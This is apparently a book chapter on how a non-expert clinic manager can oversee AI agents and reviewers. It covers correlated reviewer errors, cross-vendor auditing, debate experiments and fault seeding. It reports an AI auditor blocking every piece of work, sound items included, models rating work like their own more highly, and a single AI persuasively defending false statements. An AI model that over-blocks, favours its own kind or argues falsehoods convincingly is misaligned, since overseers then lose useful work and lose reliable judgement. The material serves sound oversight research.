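The clinic manager would recreate the old Gujarat system if she let the software supplier arrange the security test and add it to the bill. She could instead choose the tester herself, agree a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and pay a second tester to repeat a few tests that she picks at random. She doesn't need to understand the tests to do this. But she also has an interest in the result, since she may want to open on Monday, and a tester who knows that may feel some pressure to sign off.

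Better incentives help when auditors know the truth and hide it, but they help much less when a tester fails to see the flaw.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can catch honest mistakes that the first one missed, but helps less when both tend to miss the same faults. This tendency is called correlated error.

Suppose each reviewer misses a share q of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is q × q. If the misses have correlation r, the share is larger:

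share missed by both = q² + r·q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the variance of one reviewer's misses, counting each fault as 1 if the reviewer misses it and 0 if not. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, the amount by which the overlap exceeds chance. When r = 1, the formula reduces to q because the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed.

If a system has 100 faults and each reviewer misses 40 per cent of them, one reviewer leaves 40 faults. A second reviewer reduces that to 16 if the two reviewers' misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only to 28 if r = 0.5. The correlation halves the number of extra faults the second reviewer finds, from 24 to 12.

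The manager cannot tell which case she is in, because two reviewers with the same blind spot will agree, and to her that looks like confirmation. To work out r, she would need to know which faults both reviewers missed. That requires a test with known faults, a method described later.

### Programs that failed together

In the 1970s, some engineers developed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The engineers assumed that r would be near zero if the teams worked without communicating. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

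In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, without communicating, that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random ones. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Their conclusion, as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level, but only for "the particular problem that was programmed". Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers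 accused them of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Over the next million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

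Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. One of the launch conditions depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the two outermost points are at opposite ends of that circle's diameter. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be enormous when they are nearly in line, and so wrongly reported that the points would not fit. The bug appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages.

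A majority vote among three programs still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared.

Some of the shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Two excellent testers at the clinic could likewise make the same mistake if the manager's requirements had a gap, because both would work from those requirements.

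Both experiments measured the mistakes people and agents made when writing programs, not when reviewing them. A programmer who would use the wrong circle would probably also approve it in someone else's code, but neither experiment tested that.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Most direct measurements of shared errors among AI models come from multiple-choice questions, where such errors are easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent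 by chance.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models also resembled each other more than weak ones did, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. This is a problem for a supervisor, who would normally want the best model as the worker and the next best as the reviewer.

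Buying AI products from two companies does not guarantee getting two different models. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Adding more models helps less than the number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges:

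effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and those people disagreed a good deal on some items, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of ten models, which was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

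If the clinic's two reviewers were as correlated as Kohli's judges, both would miss about 25 of the 100 faults, compared with 16 if they were independent. Judging sentences is very different from finding security holes, though, so the estimate of 25 is only a rough guide.

### Different models reviewing the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a situation closer to the clinic's problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. Various models reviewed the work. The most relevant reviewers here are Claude, in a fresh session without the conversation that had produced the work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

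| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 |
| One by each | 85 of 150 |

The mixed pair did clearly better than two reviews by Claude. But GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as Claude did in two attempts, so the gain could come from using a stronger reviewer as much as from using a different one. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. Of the 145 errors with complete data for both pairs, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

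The two reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.4, both missed the same 65 of the 150 errors, so 43 per cent remained after both reviews. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.31, which means their blind spots overlapped but were somewhat different.

Song's other comparisons give little evidence that a fresh session is enough. On a 100-point scale that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude scored 28.6 when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session and 27.1 when it did so in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking it to review a second time in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7.

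These results warrant some caution. Song published them alone, could not check Claude's review records against the model's raw output, and dropped one set that looked doubtful. The scoring program may also have undercounted what Claude found, because it searched partly for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

A larger panel did not close the gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), where five models reviewed 150 code samples and none found anything in 19 of them. Asking a model to write tests instead of reading the code may not add a different view either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) summarises earlier research in which model-written tests tended to focus on the kinds of mistake that models make rather than the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

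### CrossAudit

Favouritism may also make a model lenient towards work like its own. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models recognise their own text and rate it more highly, and that training a model to recognise its text better increased this favouritism. Two later studies weaken that finding. One showed that much of the preference reflected real differences in quality. The other repeated the tests with authorship hidden, and only about half of the significant cases held up. Goel and colleagues found a milder, wider form of the bias, in which models used as judges gave higher marks to any model whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a stronger Llama model 67 per cent.

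Dong and Chen designed CrossAudit to keep a model from judging its own family's work. It supervises AI agents that carry out scientific research, and it handles each piece of work in the same way:

1. An agent from one vendor finishes a piece of work, such as a set of calculations, and saves it where the auditor can read but not change it.
2. Ordinary scripts check whatever a fixed rule can settle, such as missing units or files in the wrong format. If a script finds a serious failure, the work stops there, and no model can overrule it.
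3. A model from a second vendor audits the work against a rulebook that a person wrote. It sees the saved files but not the first agent's instructions or reasoning.
4. The auditor may block the work only by citing a rule serious enough to justify it. It can record matters of taste as advice, which blocks nothing. If its report cites no rules at all, the case goes to a person.
5. The first agent revises blocked work and submits it again. After three rounds without agreement, a person decides.

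This gives the auditor three of the four kinds of independence: it did not do the work, it has not seen the reasoning, and the scripts add a different method. Nobody pays either model, but the person who runs the system chooses both vendors and could rerun an audit until it passes, as Dong and Chen acknowledge.

The scripts may be the most valuable part. While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen had a model check whether pairs of numbers matched after a change of units. It gave the right conversion factor but multiplied incorrectly, with errors up to 20 times as large as the discrepancy it was judging. A four-line script gets the same comparison right every time. They tried this on only five pieces of work, but it is a good reason to use a script instead of a second model when a script can do the check.

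Dong and Chen also ran a trial with 30 artificial pieces of work, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects. The answer key had been publicly readable from the start, so the trial was not properly blinded. An audit of the project by another vendor's model found the mistake, and Dong and Chen published corrected results. Claude caught 38 of the 43 defects and GPT-5.1 caught 41 under the more lenient scoring. Chance could explain the difference, so the trial did not show either vendor to be better. It also could not show that using a second vendor helps, because a script had generated the work and neither model was auditing its own family's output.

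GPT-5.1's 41 looks less impressive given that it blocked all 30 pieces of work, including the 10 with nothing wrong. Its verdicts therefore couldn't help a manager tell good work from bad. It also reported so many problems that its reports still matched about 32 of the 43 defects when Dong and Chen shuffled the answer key at random.

One ambiguous rule seems to explain many of the false alarms. The rulebook required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry" in a results file, but some routine figures about the calculation had units and no sources. Claude interpreted the rule as excluding these figures, while GPT-5.1 took it literally. Dong and Chen rewrote the rule. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested models as reviewers of code for computer chips, likewise warns that rejecting correct work is the failure most likely to make an AI reviewer unusable. It recommends combining different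 models rather than running one model repeatedly, and asking for the reasoning before the verdict.

A version of CrossAudit has also supervised a real chemistry project. In 21 audits it raised 23 distinct problems, and the auditor accepted the research agent's fixes for 20 of them. There was no comparison project without audits, so nobody knows how many of those problems would have been found anyway.

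The clinic could copy most of the arrangement, but two parts assume domain knowledge. Somebody has to write the rulebook, and Dong and Chen want every rule that can block work to be clear enough for a competent reader to apply without further judgement. A person also has to settle the cases that the models cannot. In a laboratory that person is a scientist, but in the clinic it would be the manager, who would receive the disputes she is least able to judge.

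### What the manager can arrange herself

She can choose and pay the reviewer herself, and refuse any test the supplier arranged. She can give the reviewer the software and the written requirements, but not the agent's account of its work. If she uses an AI reviewer, she can open a fresh session with another company's model and ask both suppliers in writing which model their product runs on. She should also ask a human tester which AI model they use, if any, because a tester who pastes the code into the model that wrote it and passes on the answer adds little.

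She can also insist on a mix of methods, such as having one person read the backup code and another run the restore test. Having two people read the same code would probably take about as much effort, and their checks would overlap more. She can see that the two methods are different without knowing how either works.

She cannot tell how much her reviewers' blind spots overlap. Two clean reports might mean that the system is sound or that both reviewers missed the same flaw. Choosing the two best models may even increase the overlap, if the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found still holds for today's models.

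A blind spot shared by every available model is harder to catch. If the models all learned from public code that uses an unsafe component, they may all fail to flag it, and adding a fifth model to the other four would not help. A human security tester who has seen an attack on that component could catch the flaw, as could a script that carries out the attack, but somebody has to know about the attack first. Until then, the clinic depends on controls that work even if nobody finds the flaw, such as blocking the agent's account from deleting records and keeping a backup that the clinic has tested by restoring it.

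## Deciding between experts who disagree

When two reviewers disagree, the clinic manager has to decide between them. Suppose one finds no privacy problems in the booking system, while the other reports that any logged-in patient can read other people's records by changing a number in the page's web address. The clinic is due to open on Monday, and the manager cannot read the code.

She can settle this dispute by watching the second reviewer log in as one invented patient and try to open another's record. If the record appears, the flaw is real. Other disputes can't be tested this way. If the reviewers disagree about whether an encryption method will withstand an attack five years from now, she may have to decide which of them to believe.

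In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could sensibly choose between experts who disagree. He distinguished exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, from esoteric ones, which only people trained in the field can judge. The problem arises when two apparent experts make conflicting esoteric statements.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman thought a novice could draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, qualified people's assessments of the experts (including the credentials the experts have earned), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

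A novice who cannot follow the arguments may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman considered this indirect evidence of who knows more. He also recognized the main objection, that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. AI systems make this problem worse because a language model can reply smoothly to any objection, whether or not it has a good answer.

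Counting experts seems safer, but Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing if they repeat whatever the guru says. The value of a second expert's agreement depends on a ratio:

strength of agreement = chance of agreeing if the first expert is right ÷ chance of agreeing if the first expert is wrong

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. Both chances are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. For example, if the followers chose their guru carefully, their choice is some evidence about the guru. AI models tend to share errors, so a third model's agreement with the first reviewer is weak evidence.

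A novice who chooses between experts by their credentials still has to judge whether to trust whoever awarded those credentials. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its benchmark scores. These are less informative than human qualifications because a model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easy one.

Experts' interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover, since she can ask who pays whom. However, a biased expert may be right, and both experts may have something to gain. An AI reviewer has no salary to protect, but its developer may have trained it on people's approval, and it may favour work like its own. The manager can also bias the reviewer by asking a question that suggests the answer she wants, such as "Is this safe enough to open on Monday?"

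Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's current answer may still be able to judge past ones because, Goldman argued, some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. For example, only an astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse a century from now, but anyone alive on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice can never confirm in this way that nobody can break into a system. An AI model's track record is easy to build, because an engineer can give it hundreds of test tasks, but the record may no longer apply when the supplier changes the model.

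*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices should not try to settle the technical issue themselves, but doubts that the alternatives reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. That doubt seems fair when the experts are two AI reviewers, because the manager may find that both have excellent scores, neither has a financial interest, and each can answer every objection.

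### How courts choose which experts to hear

American judges regularly face rival scientists whom the opposing parties have hired. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families argued that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court used the case to explain what a federal judge must do before letting a jury hear a scientific expert. The judge has to look at the expert's method rather than the conclusion, and can ask:

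- whether anyone can test the theory, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published the work
- how often the method goes wrong, and what standards control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

These look like questions that someone without scientific training could ask. The first draws on falsifiability, the idea that some possible observation must be able to prove a scientific theory wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant to make a theory's scientific status depend on falsifiability, and suspected some other judges would not either. He accepted that judges had to screen experts, but did not think this required them to become "amateur scientists".

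*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about screening expert evidence under the *Daubert* criteria. Most supported the screening role and called the criteria useful. When asked how they would apply them, only about one judge in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about the same share understood error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance. Some may have understood more than they could explain in an interview, and the survey did not examine their rulings. Still, the results suggest that people can find a list of questions helpful without knowing what a good answer would be.

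The main change since then is an amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2023. It makes clear that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Some federal judges had been admitting doubtful testimony and leaving the jury to decide how much weight it deserved. The amendment also makes clear that the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts, though it doesn't give judges any statistical expertise.

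Judges also have help that the clinic manager lacks. Each side's lawyers look for weaknesses in the other side's expert and question that expert under oath. A judge can appoint an independent expert, though few do. The manager could do something similar by paying a third person to examine only the point in dispute, which should cost less than another full review.

She can also use a burden of proof. Opening a week late would probably do less harm than exposing patients' records, so whoever wants to open should have to show that the reported flaw is absent or fixed. But the reviewer who reported the flaw should have to describe it specifically, because a clinic that gave way to every vague objection might never open. In the CrossAudit trial, GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 pieces of work, including the sound ones.

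### Letting two AI systems argue

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which is right. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Asking an agent to defend its own work is a kind of consultancy.

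In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with questioning a single AI model, using participants recruited online. Each participant first chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. One pair, for example, was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had paid for research and then given up. The participant then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, or questioned a single copy that defended one statement. Afterward, the participant chose again.

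| | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Chance is unlikely to explain that (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). But the group's final score of 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Because the group began below 50 per cent, some of the gain could have come from people dropping a bad first guess and guessing again. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups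 this small.

The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker. Carro and colleagues say it does, because people who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic scored 58.4 per cent. But a test of whether this group beat 50 per cent, again corrected for multiple tests, gave a p-value of 1.0, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the benefit carried over. The estimated range for the true score is 49 to 67 per cent, which allows for no benefit or a substantial one.

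The consultancy result is the most worrying for the clinic manager. People who questioned a single AI system became much more confident but no more accurate. The test was somewhat harsh, because the system defended false statements as often as true ones, and a real agent should be right more often than that. Still, questioning the system did not help people tell when the system was wrong.

Carro and colleagues also grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups, which made them more confident but left their accuracy at about 62 per cent. The manager could therefore ask two colleagues to read both reviewers' arguments and write down a verdict before anyone discusses it.

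These questions were much simpler than a dispute over encryption. The answer to each depended on a fact. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts in each field verify them.

Earlier experiments help to explain when debate works. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge could not see, and judges answered correctly 84 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 74 per cent with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also found a benefit with hidden texts, using AI debaters. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges who had all the information in front of them, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The judges in the hidden-text experiments would have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. The clinic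 manager can already read the code but lacks the expertise to understand it, so a debater who quotes the crucial line to her does not help her much.

### Letting an AI system judge

She could let another AI system decide, but debate does not reliably help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

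*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate in which one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, which has no critic. The score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, and it rose mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

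The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. The useful critiques gave the judge something to check, such as an input that made the program fail. One critique with an example to try would probably help the clinic manager more than a long exchange between the reviewers.

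### Accepting a claim one check at a time

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, called an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier tests it with checks that a false claim would probably fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this method to a person questioning an AI system. The person may ask anything, but only passed checks count towards accepting the claim.

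The running example is a conference schedule that an AI system reports has no conflicts. Before questioning the system, the organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". She draws one at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if they differ and draws another requirement if they match.

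Two things can go wrong with a check. It may pass a false claim even when the person carries it out correctly, because she happened to draw a requirement that the schedule meets. Call that chance q. She may also carry the check out wrongly, for instance by misreading a time. If c is her chance of doing it correctly, and a bungled check always passes in the worst case, then:

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

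chance that it passes n checks ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

Suppose a check catches a false claim half the time (q = 0.5) and the person carries out 95 per cent of checks correctly (c = 0.95). A false claim then has at most a 52.5 per cent chance of passing one check. More checks reduce that chance quickly, but with each one the person could mistakenly reject a true claim.

| Checks, all of which must pass | A false claim gets through | A true claim gets through |
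|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 52.5% | at least 95% |
| 5 | at most 4.0% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.2% | at least 60% |

The last column assumes that the AI system always supplies the information she asks for. The limit on false claims doesn't depend on that assumption, and it holds even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything she has asked so far, as long as q and c are right for every round.

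Some tasks have a simple check that catches a false claim at least half the time. To test whether a computer has multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly, you can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones. If the answer is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks let a false result through at most 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for one complete recalculation. The recalculation is exact in principle, but harder for a person to carry out. Zhang and colleagues assumed how much harder, and when they halved the assumed difficulty, the rate for the recalculation fell to 3.4 per cent.

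Checks on a long list are much weaker. If a schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random draw finds the problem one time in a hundred. With c at 0.9, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. If she chose four checks in five by hunch and only one in five at random, she would need 1,663. She would almost certainly make a mistake and reject a good schedule long before then. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Similarly, if the clinic's agent has moved 4,000 patient records, comparing 20 at random with the originals will probably reveal widespread damage but miss an allergy left out of a single record.

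The guarantee also depends on several other assumptions that could easily fail in the clinic. Someone has to write a complete list of requirements, which takes an expert for a secure booking system. The original records have to be correct. The value of c must hold in every round, even when the manager is tired or the agent presents accurate information confusingly, so an average from a study of other people would not establish it. Each revised version also needs a new review. If a supplier submitted 20 faulty versions and each had an independent 4 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 56 per cent.

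Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another without the prescribed checks, but they have not tested the method on people. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67 per cent of its right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones. One possible reason is that Haiku knew too little about the harder subjects to ask about the parts that mattered, a problem the manager also has.

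### Questions for any expert

*Supervising AI* (Neely, 2026) describes a consultant who built a tool with an AI agent but could not fully understand the code. She had the agent draw a picture of the tool, then kept asking why it had ranked one workflow above another. Neely compares this to questioning an expert witness about the conclusion rather than the method, the reverse of what judges are asked to do under *Daubert*. The approach makes sense here because the consultant knew about workflows and could recognise an odd ranking. But Neely's account is second-hand and does not report whether the consultant's questions uncovered any mistakes.

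The clinic manager can question both the conclusion and the method. Her questions are more useful if she can check the answers against something other than the expert's word.

| Question | What the manager can check |
|---|---|
| Can you show me the fault? | Whether the other patient's record opens |
| What would we see if you were wrong, and did you look for it? | Whether there is a dated result of that test |
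| How often does your method miss a fault like this? | Whether the figure comes from a test on known faults, and who ran it |
| What did you leave out? | Whether the clinic uses those parts |
| What is the other reviewer's best argument, and what is your answer? | Whether the other reviewer accepts the summary as fair |
| Who pays you, and does the fee depend on the result? | The contract |

A reviewer who answers every question well may still have the facts wrong. A good answer is evidence of accuracy only if someone who was wrong would have struggled to give it. This is often true of people. A plumber bluffing about encryption will probably hesitate or misuse a word, and someone who speaks easily about it has usually spent years learning it. An AI model can produce equally fluent answers about encryption, tax law and plumbing, so its fluency is weak evidence that its answers on any of them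 are correct.

Goldman's ratio shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the manager initially thinks a reviewer is as likely to be right as wrong. If human experts give a convincing answer 80 per cent of the time when they are right and 20 per cent when they are wrong, a convincing answer should raise her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. If an AI model convinces her 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 85 per cent when it is wrong, its convincing answer should raise her confidence only to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but the consultancy experiment's result is consistent with them. One model defended true statements to some people and false ones to others, and the people who questioned it ended up right about half the time.

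The manager can open a new session and ask the same model to argue the opposite case. If she finds both arguments equally convincing, neither should affect her decision. A demonstration is much harder to fake, because a reviewer cannot make the system open another patient's record just by arguing that it will, while the manager watches from her own computer.

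## Measuring how many faults the checkers catch

A reviewer can show the clinic manager the faults it found, but not the ones it missed. If a security tester reports three problems in the booking system, the manager cannot tell whether there were three or thirty. She can still estimate how good the tester is, because measuring a checker mostly involves counting.

### What trained inspectors miss

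In 2012 Judi See, a human-factors specialist at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, reviewed research on visual inspection going back to the 1950s. She reported in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) that error rates of 20 to 30 per cent are common, that inspectors miss faults more often than they raise false alarms, and that no defect is obvious enough for every inspector to detect. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that the 20 to 30 per cent figure comes from work published in 1975 and applies to complex inspections. In very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the rate can be as low as one in a thousand.

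False alarms matter too. In a later experiment, reported in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, but also 35 per cent of the good ones. If 10 parts in every 100 were defective, inspectors like these would reject about 40, and nearly four in five of those would be good.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive ran a trial of ultrasonic inspection, in which an operator sends sound into metal and looks for echoes from cracks. Researchers built welded test pieces containing defects, placed them where they were awkward to reach, as on a real site, and later cut them open to confirm what was there. The operators were all qualified and averaged 15 years in the field. Bainbridge and McGrath (2001), in *Non-Destructive Testing*, report that the 16 operators who inspected most of the pieces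 each found between 30 and 70 per cent of 20 defects. From their figures, the overall detection rate works out at 56 per cent, with few false alarms. But on one simple straight weld, almost every operator found every defect.

Three operators did well on an old boiler that most of the others could not manage, but nothing about their age, experience or qualifications set them apart. See and colleagues report that a research team collected data from more than 1,000 baggage screeners at US airports and found no aptitude test, or group of tests, that explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in their accuracy. The manager will probably have to measure how much her reviewers catch if she wants to know.

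### Planting known faults

The ultrasonic trial could measure misses because the researchers knew where the defects were. The manager can arrange the same thing with seeded faults.

1. An engineer copies the booking system and plants 20 faults in the copy, such as a page that shows one patient's bill to another. The engineer keeps a list of them.
2. The manager gives the copy to the reviewer without the list.
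3. The engineer compares the reviewer's report with the list. The reviewer has found 15 of the 20 seeded faults, and also 30 real ones that nobody knew about.
4. The engineer destroys the copy, and the agent repairs the 30 real faults in the original.

It is important to plant faults only in a copy of the work. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* repeats a handbook's warning that planting faults in software "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there".

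The manager can now estimate how many real faults the reviewer missed:

detection rate = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

real faults in total ≈ 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

About 10 real faults therefore remain. This figure is rough, because a reviewer who normally finds anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent of such faults could plausibly find 15 of the 20 seeded ones. The real total could be between 34 and 56, which would leave 4 to 26 still to find. Seeding 80 faults would narrow the range for the total to about 36 to 47 at the same detection rate, but someone would have to write the extra faults.

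The calculation also assumes that the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches 75 per cent of the seeded faults but only half of the real ones, there are 60 real faults and 30 remain, three times as many as the manager thinks.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 programs that did the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Both seeded and real errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which loosely supports the assumption. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so a batch of 20 could be unusually easy by chance. Occasionally, a seeded error corrected a real one.

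### Who writes the faults

The manager can write a few seeded faults herself, such as one that gives the bookkeeper access to diagnoses, but she cannot write the technical ones. If she asks the reviewing model to write them, it will probably choose faults it already looks for, and its score will overstate how many faults it catches. An engineer could write them instead, or adapt faults that people have found in similar systems.

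A program can also generate faults by making small changes to the code. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, measured how many of these machine-made faults a large number of test suites detected, and did the same for real and handwritten faults. The tests caught machine-made faults about as often as real ones, but caught handwritten faults less often. Only one of the eight programs came with real faults, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it holds for the clinic, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of the faults an engineer writes than of real ones. The manager would then overestimate how many real faults remain, which is safer than underestimating.

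The engineer should also decide before the test what counts as finding a fault, such as whether the comment "backup handling needs attention" counts as finding the missing key. One possible rule is to accept a report only if it says where the fault is and what would go wrong there. Without a rule like this, a reviewer can score well by complaining about everything, as GPT-5.1 did in the CrossAudit trial. Including some sound parts of the system and counting how often the reviewer objects to them also helps expose this.

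### Breaking the program to test its tests

Programmers use machine-made faults mainly to check automated tests, in a method called mutation testing. A tool makes one small change to the code and runs all the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the change. The tool then restores the code and repeats the process with another change, often thousands of times. At the end, it reports the share of changes that the tests caught.

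Suppose the clinic lets patients cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment, so the program checks whether at least 24 hours remain. The tool changes "at least 24" to "more than 24". If the clinic's tests cancel one appointment 30 hours ahead and another 2 hours ahead, both tests still pass, and the tool reports that the change survived. A programmer would then add a test at exactly 24 hours.

The manager can ask for this score and compare it from month to month. She cannot easily interpret a change that the tests miss, because some changes don't affect what the program does and no test could catch them. Andrews and colleagues assumed a change had no effect if none of the thousand or more tests available for a program caught it, but the clinic is unlikely to have that many tests.

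The method also cannot reveal a protection that nobody wrote. If the program never checks who is opening an invoice, there is no check for the tool to break, so a perfect score is compatible with a serious leak. The manager could look for some gaps of this kind by breaking a rule of the clinic's herself. (An operator who broke her own system to see whether its tests noticed comes up later.)

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

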